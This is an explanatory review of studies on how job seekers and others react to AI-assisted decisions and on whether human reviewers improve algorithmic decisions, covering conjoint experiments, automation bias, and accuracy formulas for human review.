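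In another experiment, Goergen and colleagues estimated how far people depart from their usual self-descriptions when they expect to be assessed. Without any assessment, participants rated their approach at an average of 5.42 on the analytical scale. The average was 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. Both groups described themselves as more analytical than usual, but the shift was more than twice as large with the AI.

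Participants answered the same questions again at least four days later, some of them with a different assessor. The researchers then supposed that an employer would select only people who scored above 6. By that standard, 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a person did. This figure probably overstates the effect, because people's answers vary from day to day and some would have crossed the threshold by chance. The researchers also chose the threshold themselves, though they found similar patterns with others.

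Participants have nothing at stake when they describe themselves in a survey, so the researchers also used a task with a real outcome. Participants applied to join an actual research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least characteristic of themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom), so a lower score means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The table shows the median scores from the four experiments that used this task.

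| Participants | AI assesses | Person assesses | Third condition |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20: AI assesses, and applicants first consider that their expectations of it may be wrong |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21: AI assesses, and applicants first write why it might focus on emotion and intuition |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19: AI assesses in the first stages, and a person makes the final decision |

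The second and third experiments support the explanation that applicants act on a belief about what AI values. Prompting people to question that belief eliminated or even reversed the effect. The reversal also suggests a risk for employers, because a notice that stresses how well the software understands emotion could simply push applicants' answers in the other direction.

People consider algorithms unfair because they think the software reduces them to numbers and ignores their qualitative strengths. The same belief leads applicants to hide some of those strengths, so even software that could recognise intuition would see less evidence of it.

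The last experiment in the table comes closest to "AI screens, human decides", which is what many employers do. Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision weakened the effect but did not remove it. They presented themselves as less analytical than applicants facing only an AI, but more analytical than those facing only a person. They seem to have understood that they would need to satisfy the software before a person considered them. A recruiter who takes over at the end therefore still works with answers that applicants partly wrote for the software.

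## How much human involvement people want

In most experiments on how people react to algorithms, either the algorithm's accuracy is fixed or the participants are outsiders asked about decisions that affect someone else. An employer can learn from these experiments that applicants like a human to be in charge, but not how much they value this compared with other things the employer could pay for. The same budget might buy recruiters who make the decisions, an appeal process for rejected applicants, or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

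To compare these options, Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. They recruited the job seekers through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants.

### How the experiment worked

Researchers call this design a conjoint experiment. They describe every option by the same list of attributes and let a computer set each attribute at random. They can then infer how much participants care about appeals from the options participants choose, without asking them directly.

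The hiring systems varied in six attributes. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four attributes were whether the system had a meaningful explanation of the decision, an opt-out, an appeal, and an independent bias audit, which looks for unequal results between groups of applicants.

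To measure how an appeal affected people's choices, the researchers compared all the systems that offered one with all those that didn't. The computer assigned appeals at random, so the two sets had a similar mix of error rates, explanations and other attributes. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without. The difference of 0.156 is the appeal's average marginal component effect, the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one level of an attribute replaces another.

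| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability that people choose it |
|---|---:|
| AI suggests and human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens and human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.257 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

The two arrangements with a human, when pooled, raised the probability that participants chose a system by 0.272. Cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds had about the same effect, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. An appeal, an opt-out and an explanation each had roughly half the effect of a human decision-maker, and a bias audit had a quarter. The ranking was similar when participants rated how acceptable each system was instead of choosing between two.

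### Adding up the effects

One pair of systems shows how the effects combine. In System A, the AI decides alone, wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and gives no explanation. In System B, the AI makes suggestions and a human decides, and the system gives an explanation but wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. Both offer an appeal and an opt-out, and neither has a bias audit.

System A's lower error rate adds 0.285 to its appeal. System B's human involvement adds 0.287 and its explanation adds 0.128, for a total of 0.415 and a lead of 0.130. If job seekers would split evenly between two equally attractive systems, adding this lead to 50% gives a prediction that about 63% would choose System B, even though it turns away three times as many qualified people.

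Adding up the advantages works only when the two systems are fairly evenly matched. If one system had every advantage in the table and the other had none, the same calculation would give the better one a 155% chance of winning.

The effects that Wang and colleagues report are averages that mix how many people like a feature with how strongly they like it. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that these effects are not exchange rates, which would describe what someone would give up for something else. The effects therefore don't show that job seekers would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in exchange for a human.

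Suppose 40 of 100 job seekers detest AI deciding alone, so adding a human raises their probability of choosing a system by 0.8. The other 60 slightly prefer AI alone, so adding a human lowers their probability by 0.1. The average effect is +0.26, close to the real effect, even though most of these people would rather not have the human.

The real job seekers don't seem to have been divided this way. Among the 1,911 who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose systems with a human at a higher rate than those without, although eight choices are weak evidence about any one person. Familiarity with AI evaluation made no detectable difference. Three quarters of participants said AI had evaluated them before, and human involvement had about the same effect on their choices (0.269) as on everyone else's (0.282).

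### Why people value procedure

Researchers have two main explanations for why people care how an organisation reaches a decision. One is that a good procedure gives people some control over the result, so they value an appeal because it can correct a mistake. The other is that people infer from the procedure how the organisation regards them. Applicants may value being able to appeal to an employer, even if they never do, because it shows that their objections count.

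The two explanations make different predictions about a system that makes more mistakes. If one system wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants and another wrongly rejects 30, appeals could correct three times as many mistakes in the second. People who want an appeal in order to correct mistakes should therefore want it much more in the second system, while people who want it as a sign of respect have no particular reason to want it more.

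In the conjoint experiment, the effect of an appeal differed by only 0.001 between the two error rates. The lack of a statistically significant difference would prove little on its own, because a study with imprecise estimates can miss a real difference. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data were precise enough to rule out any difference big enough to matter.

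Before examining the data, the researchers decided to treat a change of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, fell within those limits. The interval for the appeal ran from −0.020 to +0.022, so it passed easily. The opt-out and the bias audit also passed, with estimated changes of 0.005 and 0.012. The 0.05 limit is a matter of judgement, but the appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a limit of 0.03.

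These results, like older research, suggest that people want procedure for reasons beyond correcting errors. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that people consider a decision fairer if they can have their say, even when they speak too late to change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the allowed adjustments are too small to help much.

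But the experiment doesn't rule out a more complicated version of the error-correction view. When a system makes many mistakes, applicants might want an appeal more but also trust it less because the same employer runs it, and the two reactions could cancel out. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that applicants might take the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one in ten qualified applicants, so an appeal still had many errors to correct. A system with almost no errors would test the error-correction view more strictly.

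The researchers also cite a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues. It found that people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy, but considered this less important as accuracy rose.

Human involvement was the only feature that failed the equivalence test. It raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, 0.289 at 20%, and 0.239 at 30%. If people wanted a human mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, the effect should have grown with the error rate. The drop at 30% may not mean much, though, because it was no longer statistically significant under a different statistical model.

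A more accurate model probably won't stop applicants from wanting a human involved in the decision or the option to appeal. An appeal also doesn't seem to replace a human decision-maker, since applicants valued being able to appeal at least as much when a human was already involved as when the AI decided alone.

### Who has the last word

Of the two arrangements with a human, job seekers preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens, human decides" by only 0.030, which may be the most surprising result in the experiment.

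The difference is large for an applicant whom the AI would reject, because a recruiter reads her application only under the first arrangement. Yet the preference changed by only 0.005 between the lowest and highest error rates, although people who wanted a human to catch wrongful rejections should care more about this difference as such rejections become more common.

People may care more about who makes the final decision than about who makes most of the decisions. Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Who should be first?* by changing the order in which AI and humans judge people. In their first experiment, 134 American employees considered a two-stage job interview in which either the AI made the first decision and a human the second, or the other way round. A second experiment used promotions and also varied how capable the AI was.

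Participants thought the AI's abilities matched its power less well when it decided last, and this made the procedure seem less fair. Jiang and colleagues argue that people see the second stage as more powerful because it determines who gets the job, while the first only determines who remains a candidate. The order mattered less when the AI was more capable, so people may object less to AI making the final decision if they come to see it as more capable.

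This view of power makes sense only for applicants who reach the second stage. If 200 people apply for a job, the AI cuts the list to 10, and a manager hires one, then the AI has made 190 of the 199 rejections, and those are as final as the manager's nine. An employer could therefore win much of the approval that comes with human involvement by putting a human at the end of the process, while AI alone still rejects almost everyone.

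### Two studies in which a human made little difference

The preference for a human looks strong in the conjoint experiment, but two earlier studies found almost no benefit from adding one.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. (Ruotong Wang, the first author, is a different person from Chuyao Wang, who led the conjoint experiment.) Some workers there hold a "Masters" qualification that gives them access to better-paid tasks. The researchers told participants that a new algorithm would decide who got the qualification, asked for their worker IDs, and then told each of them that they had passed or failed. The result was random, as the researchers explained at the end.

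Some participants read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that staff then considered the algorithm's decision case by case. Among the 579 participants analyzed, staff involvement raised the perceived fairness of the process by only 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. Given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to +0.31. By comparison, failing instead of passing lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points, and learning that the algorithm made more errors for some groups lowered it by 0.40.

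The average effect may be small because people reacted in opposite ways. In written comments, one participant asked for human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought the process was fairer without Amazon employees, who could make mistakes. The effect may also have depended on whether participants passed. When the algorithm treated groups equally, the estimated effect of involving staff was +0.22 for people who passed and −0.20 for people who failed. This would fit Yalcin and colleagues' finding that people especially like being accepted by a human, but the evidence is weak because the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

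Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about a scenario in which a bank rejected a loan application from someone called Kim. The algorithm worked alone in half the versions, while in the rest a bank employee checked its decision whenever its confidence was low. The study also varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

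The study found no evidence that the employee made the process seem fairer. Explanations improved participants' opinion of the information Kim received, and the chance to contest the decision improved their opinion of the procedure. A further analysis suggested that human oversight might make a process seem less consistent and more open to bias. Participants may also have seen little benefit in an employee who reviews only uncertain cases, because a model can be confident and wrong.

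### When a civil servant makes the decision

Two years later, Yurrita and colleagues got a very different result with another kind of decision. Amsterdam had designed an algorithm to help staff investigate reports of illegal holiday rentals but had not put it into use. The researchers first interviewed 21 people, in Amsterdam and elsewhere, who had rented out their homes to tourists and so might have to deal with such a system.

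The interviewees were fairly positive about AI. Thirteen mentioned its ability to process data, and many thought it would be useful for initial screening. But eight expected civil servants to correct its errors, and one said "a human has to be behind it" because databases can be out of date. Several also thought an AI couldn't take their circumstances into account or let them argue their case.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 other people. In one version, the AI evaluated a reported home, and the owner got a warning letter if the AI classified the rental as illegal. In the other version, the AI only gave its output to a civil servant, who evaluated it and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles), and then the fairness of the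 process.

The presence of a civil servant improved all three ratings. It accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence, which are large effects in this kind of research. Perceived fairness rose by 1.25 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.09 points in the experiment with Mechanical Turk workers. Participants still didn't consider the decision-maker benevolent, perhaps because people rarely expect goodwill from an office that sends warning letters. The average benevolence rating was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3.

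Perceived ability and integrity statistically accounted for the civil servant's effect on perceived fairness. Perceived benevolence had no detectable relationship with fairness after adjustment for the other two ratings. Participants therefore seem to have considered the process fairer because they thought the civil servant made it more competent and principled, rather than kinder.

This explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers randomly assigned the civil servant but couldn't assign people's opinions of his ability, and someone who likes an arrangement may rate it highly on everything. Participants also answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before they rated fairness, which may have drawn their attention to who was deciding.

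If participants liked the civil servant because he seemed more competent, they presumably cared about getting the right result, which also complicates the view that people want procedure mainly as a sign of respect. But they may have been thinking of something other than the error rate. The questions about ability covered adapting to changing conditions as well as processing data, and an official who can adapt to an unusual case may be reassuring even if the algorithm makes few mistakes on average.

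### Does it matter who decides or only that a human takes part?

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because of the human's role. In their study, the civil servant made the decision with advice from the AI, whereas the humans in earlier studies supervised an AI that made the decision. Wang and colleagues explain their own results similarly. The table compares the relevant experiments, including those on customers and bonuses.

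| Experiment | What the human does | Reaction compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yalcin and colleagues, applications | Monitors the algorithm | No improvement |
| Newman and colleagues, bonuses | Can adjust the algorithm's figure by up to 10% | About as fair |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu, work qualification | Considers the algorithm's decisions case by case | About as fair |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loan | Checks the algorithm's uncertain decisions | No detectable difference |
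| Newman and colleagues, bonuses | Sets the bonus and can consult the algorithm | Fairer |
| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Evaluates the AI's output and decides | Fairer |
| Wang and colleagues, hiring | Decides after the AI's suggestions or screening | Chosen much more often |

The pattern fits the explanation well. People reacted better whenever they were told that a human made the decision, but not when they were told that a human checked or adjusted the algorithm's decision.

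The staff at Mechanical Turk considered every worker individually, which is much more than watching a dashboard, and if they could change the result, their involvement was active. Yet it barely improved participants' opinion of the process. One possible reason is that the result was still described as "the algorithm's decision" and participants were never told that staff could overturn it. If so, it isn't enough for a human to look at every case, and people also need to know that the human has the authority to decide.

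But the experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't answer the question. The Mechanical Turk workers had just learned whether they had passed or failed, which may have mattered more to them than a single sentence about staff. Participants in the rental experiment read about someone else's case. The job seekers saw two systems side by side, which makes any difference between them easy to notice.

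People's preferences can depend on whether they see the options side by side. Yurrita and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nagtegaal of how public employees react to managers' decisions. For simple tasks, combining a human with an algorithm could make the procedure seem fairer. For complex tasks, people preferred the combination only when they could compare it directly with a human deciding alone. The conjoint experiment may likewise exaggerate how much applicants would notice a human decision-maker in real life, because most applicants see only one hiring system at a time.

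The best evidence for the explanation comes from experiments that tested both roles under the same conditions. Newman and colleagues tested them with decisions about bonuses, and Yalcin and colleagues compared a human who monitored the algorithm with one who was in charge. In both cases, people reacted better to the human who decided. But that human also did more of the work, so the experiments don't show whether people respond to the work or to the title.

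Researchers could separate the two by describing the same work in two ways. Suppose a loan officer reads every file together with the model's score and can approve or refuse any loan. One group of applicants would read that the officer decides with the model's advice, and another that the model decides and the officer can overrule it. If the first group considered the process much fairer, a bank could improve its reputation by changing only how it describes the process. Applicants' approval would then be an unreliable sign that a human is protecting them.

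### From stated choices to real applications

The job seekers in the conjoint experiment had nothing at stake. They also had to choose one of the two systems, so their answers don't show whether they would have applied to either employer. The sample came from a single online platform and doesn't represent all American job seekers.

Participants also didn't have to give anything up to get the features, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail, and a human decision can mean a longer wait for an answer. Price swayed people's choices in the survey by Bambauer and Risch, and job seekers might likewise care less about having a human involved if they had to wait three more weeks to hear back. The experiment didn't specify how good the features were either, so participants could imagine a careful recruiter and a prompt, fair-minded appeal.

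People sometimes apply to employers whose hiring methods they dislike, so counting applications is not a reliable way to learn what applicants want. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether an employer has the right to use AI in hiring decisions, and whether they would apply to an employer that does. On a 5-point scale, the average was 2.85 for the employer's right and 3.24 for the intention to apply. About 8% doubted that employers had the right but intended to apply anyway.

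Someone who needs a job often can't be choosy about whether a person or an AI reads her application. An employer might remove recruiters from the decision, see no fall in applications, and wrongly conclude that applicants didn't mind.

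## Whether human reviewers make the decisions better

Job seekers want a person to make hiring decisions, and many probably assume that the person will make them well. Whether a reviewer does so depends on two rates that applicants never see. The catch rate is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

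### When review raises accuracy

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A loan officer then reviews every decision and wrongly changes 5% of the 900 right ones, which adds 45 mistakes. If he also corrects 30% of the 100 wrong ones, he removes 30 mistakes, and the bank ends up with 885 right decisions, 15 fewer than the model got alone. If he corrects 50% instead, the bank ends up with 905. These numbers are illustrative.

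More generally, let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The right decisions after review are the right outputs that the officer left alone plus the wrong ones that he corrected:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means that

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. A model that is 90% accurate produces nine correct answers for each wrong one, so the officer's catch rate has to be more than nine times his false override rate.

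| Software accuracy | Catch rate must exceed false override rate by a factor of | Catch rate needed if the false override rate is 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible |

When software is 99% accurate, an officer who corrects every mistake still lowers accuracy if he also changes more than about 1% of the right answers. Review becomes harder to justify as software improves. An officer who improved decisions with the bank's old model may make them worse with its replacement, even if he works just as carefully.

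An officer who confirms everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, so accuracy stays at the model's 90%. If an officer ignores the model and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is, he catches 80% of its mistakes but overturns 20% of its correct decisions, and overall accuracy falls to 80%. To be more accurate than either the model or himself working alone, he has to be able to tell when the model is wrong.

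The formula applies only to yes-or-no decisions, where reversing a wrong answer always makes it right. A manager who changes an employee's rating from two to four may replace one wrong rating with another. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank might accept 45 new mistakes in exchange for 30 corrections if the corrections gave loans to good borrowers who had been rejected and the new mistakes were small loans that went unpaid.

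### What experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

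People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when participants chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does.

The first comparison suggests that a bank whose officers already make the decisions would benefit from giving them a model's score. The second is more relevant to a bank that already has a good model and wants to know whether adding an officer would help.

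Whether adding a person improved decisions depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%.

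The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, although they did not test it directly. It is a problem for companies that know little about the task themselves and so add reviewers to monitor the AI.

Most of these experiments predate the spread of generative AI, so the same researchers repeated their analysis with newer studies. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, all on people working with generative AI. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

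The second figure is less certain than the size of the project suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, though a second AI agent checked more. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably underrepresented. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies produced the same pattern, and it has persisted as AI has become more capable.

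Neither average is enough to decide what a particular bank should do. Results varied widely between experiments, and researchers often recruited online workers or students for tasks that took only minutes. A loan officer with 15 years of experience might do much better than these participants, or might do worse because of habits acquired on the job.

### How reviewers go wrong

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested reviewers on a task that resembles university admissions. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each of a set of American high school students to predict how they had ranked in a maths test. For every block of five predictions, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or another person. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate.

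One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, and the other could adjust them. The option to adjust increased how often people chose to use the model by 7 percentage points, from 66%. They also felt more confident in their predictions, but those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 for the unchanged estimates.

The loss is small. A company should worry more about which estimates participants adjusted. Reviewers are supposed to be most useful when the software is badly wrong, but participants adjusted only 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust the worst estimates, they moved them less.

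Participants could not have recognised many of the worst errors, because they saw only each student's profile. A model is badly wrong about a student when she is very unlike other students with the same profile, and the profile does not show that difference.

Sele and Chugunova's participants intervened often and badly. Other reviewers hardly intervene at all because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice. For example, police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

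Green reviewed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that rely on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often detain defendants whom the algorithm would release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An official can comply with a rule that requires a human to have the final say while never overriding the software, or while overriding it for bad reasons.

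He also thinks that oversight rules can make matters worse by reassuring people that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, he would rather agencies improve it or stop using it. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that their form of oversight works and let the public review that evidence.

Automation bias is not universal, though. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The experiments found no evidence that participants followed the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

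The second experiment found a different problem, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

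Dutch police officers were also selective in an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Reviewers like these can catch a model's mistakes when their intuition is good. But they will also reject correct recommendations that go against their intuition, so they gain little from the model.

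### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave staff a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the report for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

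For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong values, often zeros, for some of its inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers could therefore compare the score staff saw with the score the tool should have shown. An experimenter could hardly have introduced these errors on purpose, because that would have meant giving staff false information about children at risk.

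Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

They were less good at recognising false alarms. Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it had marked by mistake. In other words, they dropped 43% of the mistaken ones and 34% overall. They were somewhat selective, but a tool whose alarms were usually right would need a much sharper reviewer. (Dropping a correctly marked report isn't always an error, because staff also have to consider recent investigations and the details of the call.)

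The researchers give two likely reasons for the good results. Staff could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Both explanations are plausible but untested, since the study examined past decisions. If the second is right, companies that introduce AI today may lose this advantage, because in ten years many of their reviewers will never have worked without it.

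Green cites this hotline as an exception to his general conclusion. It is one workplace, but its staff were trained professionals making real decisions, and few of the laboratory studies had conditions close to these.

### Reviewers and biased hiring software

In hiring, companies often present human review as protection against discrimination. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment led from the University of Washington. The researchers asked 528 Americans to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Two candidates were white, and two were either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which someone wasn't paying attention.

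Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice, and also when the simulated AI recommended one of each. But when the AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose a white majority about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, they chose a non-white majority about 91% of the time. When the AI had a more moderate bias, modelled on that of real language models, participants' choices roughly matched the AI's.

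Scepticism only partly protected participants from the AI's influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor still shifted strongly towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI favoured those candidates.

However, the four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's recommendation. This limits what the experiment can show about an AI that recommends someone plainly worse. But it captures a real difficulty with discrimination, which is that each decision can look reasonable on its own. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time may never notice that white candidates keep being chosen over equally qualified candidates of other races.

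Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, reached a more encouraging result with professional recruiters. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, helps companies find candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Its recruiters first see a list of AI-recommended candidates. They can look through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by themselves. The database hides names, photos and gender.

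The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom recruiters contacted, so a ratio of 1 means parity and a ratio below 1 means women were underrepresented.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---:|
| Top AI recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skips the recommendations and searches | 0.813 |
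| Recruiter checks the recommendations, then searches | 0.854 |

Recruiters who checked the list chose a more balanced group from it than the AI's top picks (0.791), and a still more balanced group when they searched afterwards (0.876). In this case, at least, women were less underrepresented when recruiters chose than when the AI chose alone.

It is less certain that the combination does better than human searching. Kaya and Bogers report a statistically significant difference of 0.063, but the averages they give differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also decided when to check the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. If they skipped it more often for electricians and mechanics, where most candidates are men, that alone could explain the different ratios in the two sets of vacancies. Gender parity also doesn't measure the quality of the recruiters' choices, and Jobindex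 doesn't know which candidates the companies hired.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain why the recruiters resisted the AI and the online participants followed it. The recruiters had a whole database to search, while the participants had five CVs and four minutes. The recruiters also couldn't see candidates' names, which signalled race in the online experiment. A company that wants its reviewers to counteract bias should probably let them search for candidates the software missed, not just reject its suggestions.

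### What weakens a reviewer and what helps

Time pressure may make human reviewers' decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on automated advice. At Jobindex, the gender balance varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, but they didn't measure the effect.

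Good software can also make reviewers less effective. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. He calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". An officer whose model is wrong in one file out of 100 has little reason to read every file closely. So a better model may lower the officer's catch rate while raising the catch rate the bank needs.

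It also matters when reviewers see the AI's output. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants, with AI support given either before or after they formed their own view. Wrong support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. A bank could therefore have its officers record a provisional decision before they see the model's score. They would then have to assess every file from scratch, though, which would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

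Reviewers also need information that the model lacks. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw only facts the model had already used, and made its estimates worse. The hotline staff, by contrast, had the caller's account and the original records. A loan officer might learn more from calling an applicant than from rereading her file, but that takes time.

Human review can fail when reviewers are blamed more for overruling the model than for following it. If an officer approves a loan against the model's advice and the borrower defaults, he has to explain himself. If he follows the model and it is wrong, he can say that he followed it, so he learns to agree with it. Green makes a related point about government, where oversight rules move responsibility from the leaders who chose an algorithm to front-line staff with little power over it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that making people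 accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias, but a company would need to hold its officers equally accountable for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice.

Some popular remedies have weaker support. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the system. Wilson and colleagues found that participants favoured stereotyped groups less if they first took a test of unconscious associations. The shift was about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

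The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explaining the AI's output did not significantly change how well humans and AI performed together, and explanations didn't change the Dutch officers' trust. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In the 2026 analysis, people with AI improved more on people alone when the AI's output was explained. But that result doesn't show that explanations help people beat the AI, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

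Dividing the task looks more promising than having a person repeat the software's work. In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. For a loan, the model might estimate risk from the payment history while the officer finds out whether that history is misleading. The newer finding is also only a correlation, and the earlier analysis found just three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

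Companies should also compare human review with spending the same money on improving the model. In the illustration with a 50% catch rate, the officer reads 1,000 files to gain five right decisions. At ten minutes per file, that takes 167 hours, or about 33 hours for each additional right decision. Improving the model's accuracy from 90% to 90.5% would also add five right decisions. If the officer caught 80% of mistakes and wrongly changed only 2% of right decisions, he would gain 62 right decisions, at under three hours each. A bank needs to test its officer to learn his actual rates.

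### How a company can test its reviewers

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest thing to measure. Green notes that some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that the decisions are in effect automated. But a high rate doesn't show that review improves decisions. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of the estimates and made them less accurate.

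In the illustration with a 30% catch rate, the officer overrides 75 of 1,000 outputs. With that same 7.5% override rate, accuracy would be 97.5% if all the overrides were right and 82.5% if all were wrong.

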